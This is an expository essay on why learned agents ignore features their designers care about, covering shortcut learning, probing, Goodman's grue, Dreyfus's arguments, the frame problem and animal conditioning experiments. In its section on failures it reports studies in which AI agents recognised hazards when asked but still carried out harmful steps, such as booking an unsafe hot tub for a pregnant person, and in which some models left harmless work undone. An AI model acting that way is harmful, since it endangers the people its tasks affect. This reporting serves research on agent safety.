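# How a learned agent can be made to attend to features it would otherwise ignore

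## What it means for a feature to matter to a learner

Any learner, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, takes in more about its surroundings than it acts on. A feature is any property of a situation that a learner could respond to, such as a colour, a sound or the presence of an animal. In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and its engineers do not specify which features it should use. Training determines this, and the program can end up using features the engineers never considered and ignoring ones they assumed it would use.

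Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. Its engineers trained it with a reward, a number that training is designed to increase, and made the reward larger the sooner a parcel arrived. The robot's camera records the wet patches that cleaners leave on the floor, but its tyres grip well on them, so no wet patch changed the reward in months of training. The robot now drives through them and drags water down the corridor, where people slip. Its engineers want it to go round the patches, but its training never rewarded it for doing so.

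### How training settles which features count

The robot's controller is a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers that turns the camera's pixels into steering commands. Its many adjustable numbers, called weights, start out more or less random.

One way to set the weights is to train on examples. Engineers supply inputs with the right outputs, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". For each example, the training program computes how far the network's output is from the right one and whether a small increase in each weight would increase or reduce that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program goes through the whole collection this way, usually many times.

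Reinforcement learning trains a robot using reward, without right answers to compare its actions with. The robot's actions are partly random, so its runs differ slightly. Training adjusts the weights to make the actions in a run more likely if the run earned more reward than usual, and less likely if it earned less.

Both procedures adjust the network using only the error or the reward. If the same driving earns the same reward on wet and dry floors, training does not systematically push the network to treat them differently. Any difference in how it treats them comes from its random starting weights or is a side effect of something else it learned.

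Training also determines behaviour only on the training cases. Suppose every wet patch in training was a thin film from a mop. Two networks might both roll over all of them and earn the same reward, but at the first deep puddle from a burst pipe, one might drive in while the other stops as if at a hole. A learner's generalization is how it responds to cases outside its training. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data equally well, and the layout of the network is a large part of that bias.

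In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. People go by shape, but the network had learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its answers were no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have learned to use position, so the network's inductive bias, not the data, explains the difference here. A shortcut is a feature, like position in this example, that works in training but is not the one the designer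 meant, so relying on it fails when conditions change. Whether more data could ever rule out every rule but the intended one is a question for philosophical and formal argument.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two further terms to describe why a learner relies on one feature over another. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a given learner can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial datasets, each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and each feature has a value z. The feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, Pr(y = sign(z)), which is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers raised availability by making a feature larger or repeating it in the input, and lowered it by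 adding layers of scrambling. The shine of a wet floor covers much of the robot's picture, so its availability is probably high, but it is useless for predicting the reward.

A feature's availability and its predictiveness are easier to separate by construction than by measurement. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in training data and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive. An availability score taken from a trained network therefore partly reflects the network's training data.

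Salience is the broader notion of how strongly a feature affects a learner's processing and behaviour. A fire alarm is salient because it is conspicuous, a wrong note is salient to a trained musician, and water is salient to a thirsty animal. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for a pull that a person consciously feels, which nobody knows how to detect in a delivery robot.

### Four ways a feature can fail to count

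Wet floors can drop out of the robot's behaviour at several points, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest reason a learner ignores a feature is that its sensors don't detect it. If the engineers had fitted a rangefinder that measures only the distance to walls and obstacles, a film of water would not change the input, and more training would not help the agent respond to it.

A robot's camera may record a wet patch on the floor, but its network may lose that information in later processing. A network represents a feature when its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, differs consistently depending on whether the feature is present. If wet and dry floors produce the same activity in the later layers, the robot senses the wet patch without representing it. This loss can be partial. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*,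 trained image networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, and then tested how well the two features that the task did not need could be identified from the networks' activity. Those features were harder to identify than in an untrained network, but accuracy was still above chance.

Some engineers cause this loss on purpose. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained agents to represent two situations similarly whenever they bring similar rewards and lead to similar situations. On a highway-driving task, their method learned to disregard clouds, weather and time of day. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer kind of planning system. This makes a system robust against distraction, but it can also make it ignore a wet floor, since weather is irrelevant only as long as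 the reward never depends on it. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) demonstrates this drawback with simulated combination locks. An agent learned a representation of one lock that kept only what predicted reward, then reused it on a second lock, where the reward depended on a dial that had not mattered before. It did worse there than an agent without such compression.

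A network can also represent a feature without using it. Researchers usually look for representations with a probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activity. A probe might tell wet floors from dry ones with near-perfect accuracy even if the network steers the same way on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, states that a good probe score does not show whether the network depends on the information. The same is true of brain activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an object's category could be read from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people sorted the objects.

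To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers alter the representation and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could still read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but swapping that activity for another image's no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, a swap changed the answer even where the probe had recovered little about the count.

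Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar split in how a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handled an inferred feature, the expertise of its conversation partner. A probe read the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 compared with 0.25 for guessing. They then took the difference in activity between conversations with more and less expert partners and added it at various layers. About 1% of the difference showed up at the end of the network when it was added at layer 8, compared with about 86% at layer 36. The method probably accounts for some of that rise, because a change made late has fewer layers left in which to fade. But changes at the later layers also altered about a third of the model's most probable next words, while changes at layer 8 altered almost none. The evidence comes from one model and 28 artificial dialogues.

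The last failure, which requires a system that can answer questions, is that the feature affects what the system does only when someone asks about it. If the robot's controller is a language model, it may well say yes when asked whether driving through a wet patch could hurt anyone, but still drive through one when delivering a parcel.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SEAM*, using agents that read mail and fill in forms for a user. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Open-weight models and the flagship models of several Chinese developers carried out the harmful step in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the researchers showed models the same pages and asked whether to go ahead, the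 models flagged the danger. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful step in at most 3.6% of runs. But in three of five configurations they also left much of the harmless work undone, so their low rates are only partly a sign that they registered the danger.

Models in simulated kitchens show a similar gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro written descriptions of each scene. It recognised 92.5% of hazards when asked about them, but corrected 60.1% when it was in control of the household task. For things that someone might trip over, it recognised 76.5% and corrected 11.8%. They ran this model on only 100 examples, and nearly all the models they tested also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had planted none, so the recognition rates somewhat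 overstate the models' ability. An instruction can also keep a model from reporting hazards that it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that four models reported dangers in driving scenes, such as a child entering the road, almost every time when asked an open question, but in 8% to 33% of cases when strictly instructed to attend to something else.

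The line between a feature a learner does not use and one it uses only when asked is not sharp. In the robot simulations of Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, and in matching tasks by chat, models flagged the hazard without being asked in 73% of the episodes in which they went on to act unsafely. In those episodes, the hazard affected what the models said but not what they chose to do.

### Three things that go by the name of attention

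Saying that the robot pays no attention to wet floors is ambiguous, because "attention" has at least three technical senses and the robot may attend to wet floors in one sense but not in another.

In the study of animals, attention is selective processing. A brain cannot fully process everything it senses, so it processes some of it further at the expense of the rest. A loud bang can trigger this extra processing, and so can the animal's own goals, as when a hungry cat listens for mice.

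In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, attention is a step in the calculation. The network cuts a text into pieces and, for each piece, computes a score for every piece it may draw on. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix information from those pieces. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and every piece of text still goes through the whole network, so a transformer has little of the scarcity that makes an animal's attention selective. A large weight on the word "wet" shows that information came from that position, but later layers may not use it.

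Saliency maps are pictures that researchers make afterwards to analyse a learner, often by colouring each pixel of an image according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. They can mislead. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that such methods can produce convincing patterns that are only weakly related to the computation they should explain. A map that highlights the wet patch is therefore a poor substitute for the direct test of drying the floor, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the robot steers differently.

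### Influence on behaviour and mattering to the agent

That test measures how much a feature affects an agent's behaviour, which is different from how much it matters to the agent. Temperature governs everything a thermostat does, yet few people would say that cold is bad for the thermostat. A dog with a thorn in its paw limps because of the pain, but the pain is also bad for the dog, and would still be bad if the dog were pinned down and could do nothing about it.

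The word "reward" blurs the distinction. If the engineers subtract a point for every wet patch the robot crosses, training will probably produce a robot that avoids them. The point is a number in the training program, and losing it need not hurt the robot. The robot's success does not settle the separate dispute over whether a system could learn to attend reliably to the right features without anything mattering to it in the fuller sense.

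### The question and the evidence that bears on it

A designer-specified feature is one that the people who build or train a system have decided it must respond to. The question is how to make the system respond to such a feature when its ordinary training would not teach it to, and keep responding in situations that training never covered.

Philosophical and formal arguments address whether data or reward could ever be enough to make a feature matter to a learner, and what else the learner would need. Animal experiments show how a neutral sight or sound comes to matter to an animal, or stops mattering, though animals have needs and inborn tendencies that a network may lack. With artificial networks, researchers can set the predictivity and availability of every feature, but they usually have to work with toy problems to do so. Tests and field reports of finished systems are closer to real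 use, but a record of failure alone seldom shows whether the system failed to represent the feature or represented it but didn't act on it. The most direct evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers pick a neglected feature, change the training to make the system attend to it, and test the result on cases the system hasn't seen.

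## Arguments that a learner must be given some sense of what matters

The delivery robot drives through wet patches because its training never rewarded it for doing anything else. Even with more training on more floors, which is the natural remedy, something besides the examples has to determine which rule a learner picks up, because any set of examples, however large, fits many different rules. Philosophers and mathematicians have shown this quite rigorously. Some also argue that the missing ingredient must be human needs and a human body, or even life itself, but those arguments are much weaker.

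### Emeralds that are both green and grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are all grue as well. The evidence therefore fits the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but under the second rule an emerald that nobody examines until 2101 will be blue.

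Almost no one would bet on blue, but it is hard to say why. One might object that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not, but Goodman replied that this depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2100 and green if nobody does. To a person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, a green thing is one that is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and bleen if nobody does, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

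Suppose a robot's engineers take away a point for every wet patch it crosses during a year of training. The robot could learn "avoid wet patches" or "avoid wet patches until the year is out", because both rules fit everything that happened in that year.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected Goodman's puzzle with an innate human ability to sort things into kinds. In a familiar example from animal training, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The reward did not teach the animal this ordering, so it must already have had some spacing of qualities, in which pink is closer to red than blue is. Without such a spacing, Quine wrote, "we could never acquire a habit", because all stimuli would be equally alike. He argued that natural selection made the innate spacing suit the world fairly well, since animals that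 generalized badly tended to die before reproducing.

A network also has a spacing of qualities before training, in that it treats some inputs as more alike than others. This spacing comes from how the input encodes the world and from the network's architecture, and it is part of the network's inductive bias. No process like natural selection has matched it to what people care about, except to the extent that engineers kept the designs that worked.

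The problem of telling good inductions from bad ones arises even without dates or odd words like "grue". Some philosophers think grue is a poor example of the problem. *Qualities, Universals, Kinds*, an essay on what John Dewey might have said about grue, accepts that the problem is important but argues that the example misconstrues it because of ambiguities in modern logic.

### Why any two things are equally alike

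In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If one counts every property that two things share and weights them all equally, a swan and a duckling are as alike as two ducklings.

Suppose birds differ in only two features, colour (yellow or grey) and size (small or large), so that there are four kinds of bird. A predicate is anything one can say that is either true or false of each kind, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same kinds. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of every bird and one that is true of none.

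Any two different kinds share exactly four predicates. A shared predicate has to be true of both kinds, but it can be true or false of each of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. A small yellow bird therefore has as many predicates in common with a large grey bird as with a large yellow one.

| Shared by a small yellow bird and a large yellow bird | Shared by a small yellow bird and a large grey bird |
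|---|---|
| yellow | either small and yellow, or large and grey |
| yellow or small | small or grey |
| yellow or large | yellow or large |
| true of every bird | true of every bird |

With n binary features, there are 2^n kinds and 2^(2^n) predicates, and any two kinds share 2^(2^n − 2) predicates. With three features, for example, there are 8 kinds and 256 predicates, and any two kinds share 64 predicates.

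Most people will feel that "yellow" should count for more than "either small and yellow, or large and grey". Watanabe agreed that some predicates must count for more, and took the theorem to show that things resemble each other only once someone or something has given the predicates different weights. Preferring short descriptions does not avoid this choice because, as in Goodman's reply, the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. Suppose we call a bird "matched" if it is small and yellow or large and grey. If we start from "yellow" and "matched", we have to describe a small bird as "either yellow and matched, or grey and unmatched".

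The theorem does not determine which weights to use. The robot can weight what its camera records so that a wet floor counts as almost the same as a dry one or as quite different, and either weighting is legitimate.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of assigning right answers to cases is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. People call this a "no free lunch" theorem, because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

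Suppose a learner has to sort the same four kinds of bird into two groups and has seen the right answer for three of them. Given what it has seen, the fourth could belong to either group. Whatever the learner guesses is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a sophisticated method and a deliberately perverse one both average 50% accuracy on the fourth kind.

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Nearly all the assignments in Wolpert's average look like coin tosses, with no relation between the answers for two almost identical photographs. Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), arguing that real data mostly have short descriptions and that neural networks, even with random weights, favour patterns with short descriptions.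 If so, one general preference for simplicity can help a great deal on very different problems, and engineers need not build in a separate bias for each.

A general bias towards simplicity is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the theorem that learning is hopeless. It probably also deals with grue, at least for learners that encode colour in the ordinary way. It helps less when a learner neglects a feature, because the unwanted rule is often just as simple as the intended one. In Geirhos and colleagues' example of stars and moons, position was as simple a rule as shape. For the robot, "take the shortest route" is simpler than "take the shortest route, but go round water", so a bias towards simplicity would make the engineers' problem worse.

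### The argument from needs and bodies

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that the missing bias had to be a human one. Neural networks were coming back into fashion, after AI researchers had spent most of the previous two decades trying to write down common sense as facts and rules. The brothers held that this had failed because everyday understanding is mostly know-how, which people never had in the form of facts. They saw more promise in networks, which can learn a task without a theory of it, but expected networks to meet the common-sense problem in another form.

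They wrote that everyone agrees an intelligent network must be able to generalize. Once it has learned to give one output for certain inputs, it should give the same output for new inputs of the same type. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same type. If the network gives an unexpected answer, its designer will call that a failure to generalize, but one could equally well conclude that the network had been using a different definition of the type all along. The brothers compared this with the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which always have more than one possible answer, although most people agree on which is reasonable.

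A designer can get round this by choosing a family of acceptable generalizations in advance and building the network so that it can learn nothing else. Enough examples will then rule out every member of the family but one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this fine for toy problems, where nobody disputes what a reasonable generalization is. But they argued that in real life much of intelligence consists in generalizing in the way that suits the context, and that a network with a fixed family cannot adapt to a context its designer did not foresee. The convolutional network in the stars and moons example was safe from the position shortcut because it could not use position, but the same restriction would make it harder to tell whether a puddle lies to the robot's left or right.

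The alternative is a network that finds humanlike generalizations from its own experience. The brothers suggested that such a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. It would also need a human sense of which responses are appropriate, so they concluded that it must share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body, with similar movements, abilities and vulnerability to injury. They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that people understand things through the purposes and practices those things belong to, so that a person sees a wet floor, for example, as something to slip on.

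Some evidence also suggested that networks, without guidance, do not organise information as people do. Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships, which people organise by features such as generation and nationality. Some of its units corresponded roughly to those features, but most had no meaning a person would recognise. From some random starting weights, the network seemed to learn the relationships without any obvious use of the human features.

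The last step of the argument is weak. People may well get their sense of relevance from their needs and bodies, but it does not follow that anything else with a similar sense must have got it the same way. A colour-blind person, for example, can learn from others which tomatoes are ripe. The brothers considered a network whose designer sets the permissible generalizations and one that learns from its own experience, but not one that learns from an enormous record of how beings with needs and bodies have described and sorted the world.

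### The tank story

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) uses a story that became famous in machine learning to show how differently a network might generalize. In the early days of neural networks, the US army wanted one that could recognise tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learned to separate the two sets and also sorted pictures held back from training, but it failed completely on a fresh batch taken in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the researchers had taken the original pictures without tanks on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

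The brothers called this a legend, and it probably is one. Fraser (1998) told it with the weather reversed, so that the tanks appeared under cloud, and admitted that it might be apocryphal. In other versions, the network learned to tell the time of day. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post that tried to trace the story's source, considered a widely reused collection of tank images but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a longer investigation, concludes that the incident probably never happened.

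The tank story is useful even if it is false, since researchers have deliberately produced the same kind of failure many times, as with the stars and moons. But even if true, it would not support the conclusion Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew from it, that a network must share the brain's structure and a human's socialization to generalize as people do. Sunlight and tanks went together in every training picture, so a person who saw the two piles of photographs without being told about tanks might also have sorted them by the weather. The network lacked the researchers' knowledge that the task was about tanks. The researchers could have supplied some of that knowledge without giving the network a body, by photographing the wood with and without tanks in both kinds of weather.

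### Concepts first, cases afterwards

The 1992 paper also proposed a remedy, at least for narrow fields of expertise. The brothers observed that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine their values, so its answers to new cases are somewhat arbitrary. Human experts, by contrast, tend to agree about what to do next, even though each has seen different cases in a different order.

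Dreyfus and Dreyfus attributed this agreement to early instruction. A beginner at chess learns rules about features that anyone can point out, such as control of the centre and the balance of material. With practice, the player starts to see aspects that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. After much more experience, a strong player sees at a glance whether to attack or defend, and eventually the right move comes to mind without deliberation. On their account, nobody could find the beginner's rules in the expert's brain, but those rules set the starting point from which experience changed it. Players who started from similar points therefore seldom disagree wildly about a position, even though their brains differ in detail.

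They suggested training networks in the same order, with concepts and rules first and large numbers of cases afterwards, but they did not know how to do it. A concept like weakness on the king's side has no strict definition. They thought it could form only through experience of many positions, so a designer would first have to model how concepts arise. They were optimistic only about isolated fields such as chess, where bodily needs and social life hardly matter.

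Neural networks learned to play chess well without the recommended instruction in concepts. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the strongest chess programs of its day. McGrath and colleagues later found, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activity, although nobody had taught it any. Whether or not AlphaZero used these concepts, it evidently did not need to be taught them when its reward, winning, already depended on everything that mattered. The proposal has more to offer in the robot's case, where the reward did not depend on wet floors. With language models, developers can now train a system on written explanations before they train it on cases.

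### Similarity learned from people

The claim that a learner must have human needs and a human body is easier to test now that models have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and pictures. If the claim were right, these models would sort the world in ways alien to people.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues gave models three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. If a model picks the hammer from a cat, a dog and a hammer, it has treated the cat and the dog as alike. From 4.7 million answers, the researchers derived 66 numbers for each object that predicted the models' choices. The numbers grouped the objects much as people do, and the researchers could interpret the individual numbers. They also matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human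 brain, including areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. The researchers concluded that the models' concepts share basic features with human ones but are not identical to them.

None of these models has ever been hungry or hurt itself, so a learner can acquire something close to a human sense of similarity without human needs or a human body. This counts directly against the strongest reading of the 1988 argument. It is consistent with Quine's view, because the spacing of qualities still had to come from somewhere, and here it came largely from what people wrote and photographed. The brothers could also reply that they said a network must share human needs if it is to learn from its own experience, as opposed to learning associations that its trainer has specified. A model trained on human writing fits neither description well, because no trainer chose the associations one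 by one, but people with needs and bodies did produce them.

Two limits of the experiment matter for the robot. Judging which of three objects is the odd one out shows little about what is relevant in a particular situation, where an ordinary object can suddenly become important. A model also may not act on the judgement it gives when asked, as with the agents that booked the hot tub. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had noticed something similar in people. When someone hears a description of a conversation or of a nail to hammer in, what they say they would do is an unreliable guide to what they do in the actual situation.

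### The frame problem

AI researchers have struggled with how to determine what is relevant in a particular situation since 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. The problem originally concerned programs that reason in formal logic. If such a program moves a parcel from one room to another, it can infer from its rules that the parcel is now in the second room. But it cannot infer that the walls are still white or that the lift is still on the third floor unless someone has written down that moving a parcel changes neither. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts stay the same unless something changes them.

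Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one. Daniel Dennett described it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

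A trained network does not get stuck like this, because it does the same amount of calculation for every picture and never goes through a list of facts. It can do this only because training has already settled which features affect its output. If training settled on the wrong features, the network will be quick and wrong, like Dennett's first robot. For networks, then, the frame problem turns back into the problem of generalization.

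### The claim that only living things can do it

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), a group of biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists, argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm could solve the problem completely. They use "relevance realization", a term from their co-author, the psychologist John Vervaeke, for the process by which a creature picks out what matters in its situation. They claim that every living thing does this, including bacteria, and that no computer program can do more than imitate parts of it.

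Their case against algorithms starts from a distinction between small and large worlds. A small world, such as a board game, has a fixed list of possible situations and moves. They argue that an algorithm always works in a small world, even in machine learning without labelled data, because somebody must first encode its problem in a definite form. Living things inhabit a large world, where nobody could list in advance all the features that might become relevant, and those that do share no property by which a program could recognise them.

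Having the program work out for itself which features to consider creates a new search problem, which needs its own list of possibilities, and deciding on that list is a further problem, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb do not help, because a creature has to recognise what sort of situation it is in before it can tell which rule applies. Organisms plainly do act sensibly, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that what organisms do cannot be wholly algorithmic.

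They also argue that a feature is relevant to a creature because it helps or hinders one of the creature's goals, so nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. In their view, machines have only the purposes people give them, but living things have goals of their own because they have to keep making themselves. In a cell, enzymes drive the reactions that build the cell's parts, including replacements for the enzymes, and if this cycle breaks, the cell dies. This gives even a bacterium the basic goal of staying alive, so a sugar gradient is good for it and a toxin is bad, whether or not it can think or is aware of anything.

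To connect the two halves, they draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an algorithmic model of a self-producing system must leave something out. They compare this with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. They do not deny that a computer can simulate many aspects of an organism.

### Objections

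Jaeger and colleagues seem to hold algorithms to a stricter standard than organisms. They argue that no algorithm could handle relevance completely, in every situation that a large world might produce. But organisms do not do that either. Moths circle lamps, and people step on wet floors. They also note that a bacterium's habit of swimming towards sugar can lead it astray, since the top of the gradient does not always have plenty of food. If the standard is doing well enough most of the time, their argument does not show that an algorithm must fall short of it.

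The endless regress argument has a similar weakness. By the paper's own account, a bacterium escapes the regress because countless generations of trial and error left it with automatic responses that usually work. Evolution supplied its frame, and training could supply a program with one in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a living thing's frame is not fixed, because its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing each other in ways nobody could list beforehand. That may be right over the long history of life, but an engineer concerned with one hazard in one building is asking for much less.

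Other critics dispute the paper's idea of computation. In a post on a personal blog, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, one reviewer objects that the argument considers only conventional computers. The reviewer cites attempts to express Rosen's self-producing systems in various formal models of computation, including networks of machines that work in parallel, and suggests that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it computes things no ordinary computer could. But nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer, so even if the reviewer is right, the paper's conclusion still holds for every machine that engineers can make.

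Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, draw a more useful distinction between being a computer and being something a computer can model. Their example is the governor on a steam engine, which controls the engine's speed by its mechanical design. Most people would say it computes nothing, yet an algorithm can describe its behaviour. Similarly, a program might reproduce what a cell does even if the cell is not a computer. They add that proofs of unpredictability in physics all depend on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. They regard both the claim that some natural processes are beyond computation and its denial as conjectures, though they lean towards taking non-algorithmic explanations of life and mind seriously. But if the question is open, the claim cannot serve as a premise in arguments about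 what trained systems will never do.

These objections weaken the point about goals less, because it does not depend on computability. Perhaps nothing can matter to a system that has nothing at stake. But this concerns what is relevant to the system, and designers want it to respond to what is relevant to them. A robot that had to keep itself alive would have a reason to look out for deep water, which could ruin its motors, but not for a thin film of water on which somebody else might slip. Researchers have written bodily needs into artificial agents as a reward, and this too guides an agent only towards what serves those needs.

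### Relevance realization put to work

Some engineers have adopted the theory but not its conclusion about computers. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) turned it into design principles for language models that must answer questions from hundreds of documents. They took from Vervaeke's work the idea that what is relevant depends on the task and changes as one learns more. A system should therefore go back over its material in light of what it has found.

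They illustrate this with the question of how many people Dracula killed on his way to England and while he was there. The novel *Dracula* consists of letters, diaries and newspaper reports, and one of the newspaper reports mentions an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. From this alone, a reader learns little about Dracula. But the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, and together the two documents show that the captain died as well.

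R3Con has a language model read each document and summarise what it contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document along with the summaries of all the others, and writes a new summary. Next it designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with names and causes, and fills it in from the original documents. Finally, an agent that writes programs uses the summaries and the structure to find the answer.

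On the CorpusQA test, R3Con answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the best of nine other methods that used the same small model or one of similar size. On a second test, Loong, it scored 37.4% against 29.0%. Its lead varied, and on Loong's legal questions it was practically level with the best alternative. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running the much larger Claude Sonnet 5, scored 70% on CorpusQA at 3.7 times the cost. Removing the summarising stage lowered R3Con's accuracy by 18 points on CorpusQA and 13 on Loong, more than removing the structure did.

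These results show that working out what is relevant to a question before trying to answer it helps. They are weaker evidence for the more distinctive idea that relevance emerges through rereading. In the first round the model reads each document without any information from the others, so rereading begins only in the second. Theologitis and colleagues report that cutting the number of rounds saves money with little loss of accuracy. However, the later stages still combine the summaries, which may partly make up for having fewer rounds.

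In R3Con, the user's question determines what counts as relevant from the start. Because the system never has to find a goal of its own, it does not test the claim that relevance requires life. Nobody asks the delivery robot whether the floor ahead is wet, so it must first determine that wetness is relevant.

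## Conditioning experiments on how animals come to heed or ignore a cue

A rat in a laboratory cage is in much the same position as the delivery robot. It sees lights, hears tones and receives food, and must learn without being told which of these are related. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how animals do this. In a conditioning experiment, they present an event before food, a shock or another outcome that already matters to the animal, and measure how its behaviour changes. A cue is a feature that an animal or person can use to predict an outcome. Animals often ignore cues that predict an outcome well, and which ones they ignore depends heavily on what else was present and what they had learned before.

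### Pigeons that learned part of a picture

George Reynolds (1961) trained two pigeons to peck a lit disc for grain. Pecking sometimes produced grain when the disc showed a white triangle on a red background, and never when it showed a white circle on green. Both birds learned to peck only at the triangle on red. Reynolds then showed them the triangle, the circle, the red light and the green light separately, without giving grain. One pigeon pecked almost only at the triangle, and the other almost only at the red light.

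Shape and colour had predicted grain equally well, so the reward favoured neither. The two birds had also behaved alike during training, and only the separate tests showed that they were following different cues. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained more pigeons on the same two pictures, and these birds were also highly selective when tested on shape and colour separately.

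In *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, Vom Saal (1967) counted at least five different uses of the word "attention" in work on animals. Reynolds proposed that an animal attends to a feature if changing or removing that feature alone changes what the animal does. Drying the floor in front of the robot to see whether it acts differently is the same test.

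A cue that never varies in training may gain no control over behavior. *Attention & Categorization*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for pecking while a 1,000 Hz tone sounded. In later tests with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, these birds pecked equally at every pitch. Another group, which had also heard a 950 Hz tone during which pecking earned nothing, pecked mostly at pitches close to 1,000 Hz. Pigeons can evidently hear the difference between such tones, but in this experiment they used it only after the reward had depended on it.

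### Overshadowing and blocking

Ivan Pavlov found that a more salient cue can reduce learning about a less salient one that comes with it, an effect called overshadowing. In one experiment, his laboratory touched a dog's skin and cooled it at the same time, then put weak acid in its mouth. After training, the touch alone made the dog salivate about as much as the combination did, but the cold alone had no effect, even though dogs learn readily about cold when it is the only cue. The textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* notes that this finding conflicts with early theories' assumption that learning about one cue is independent of training with others.

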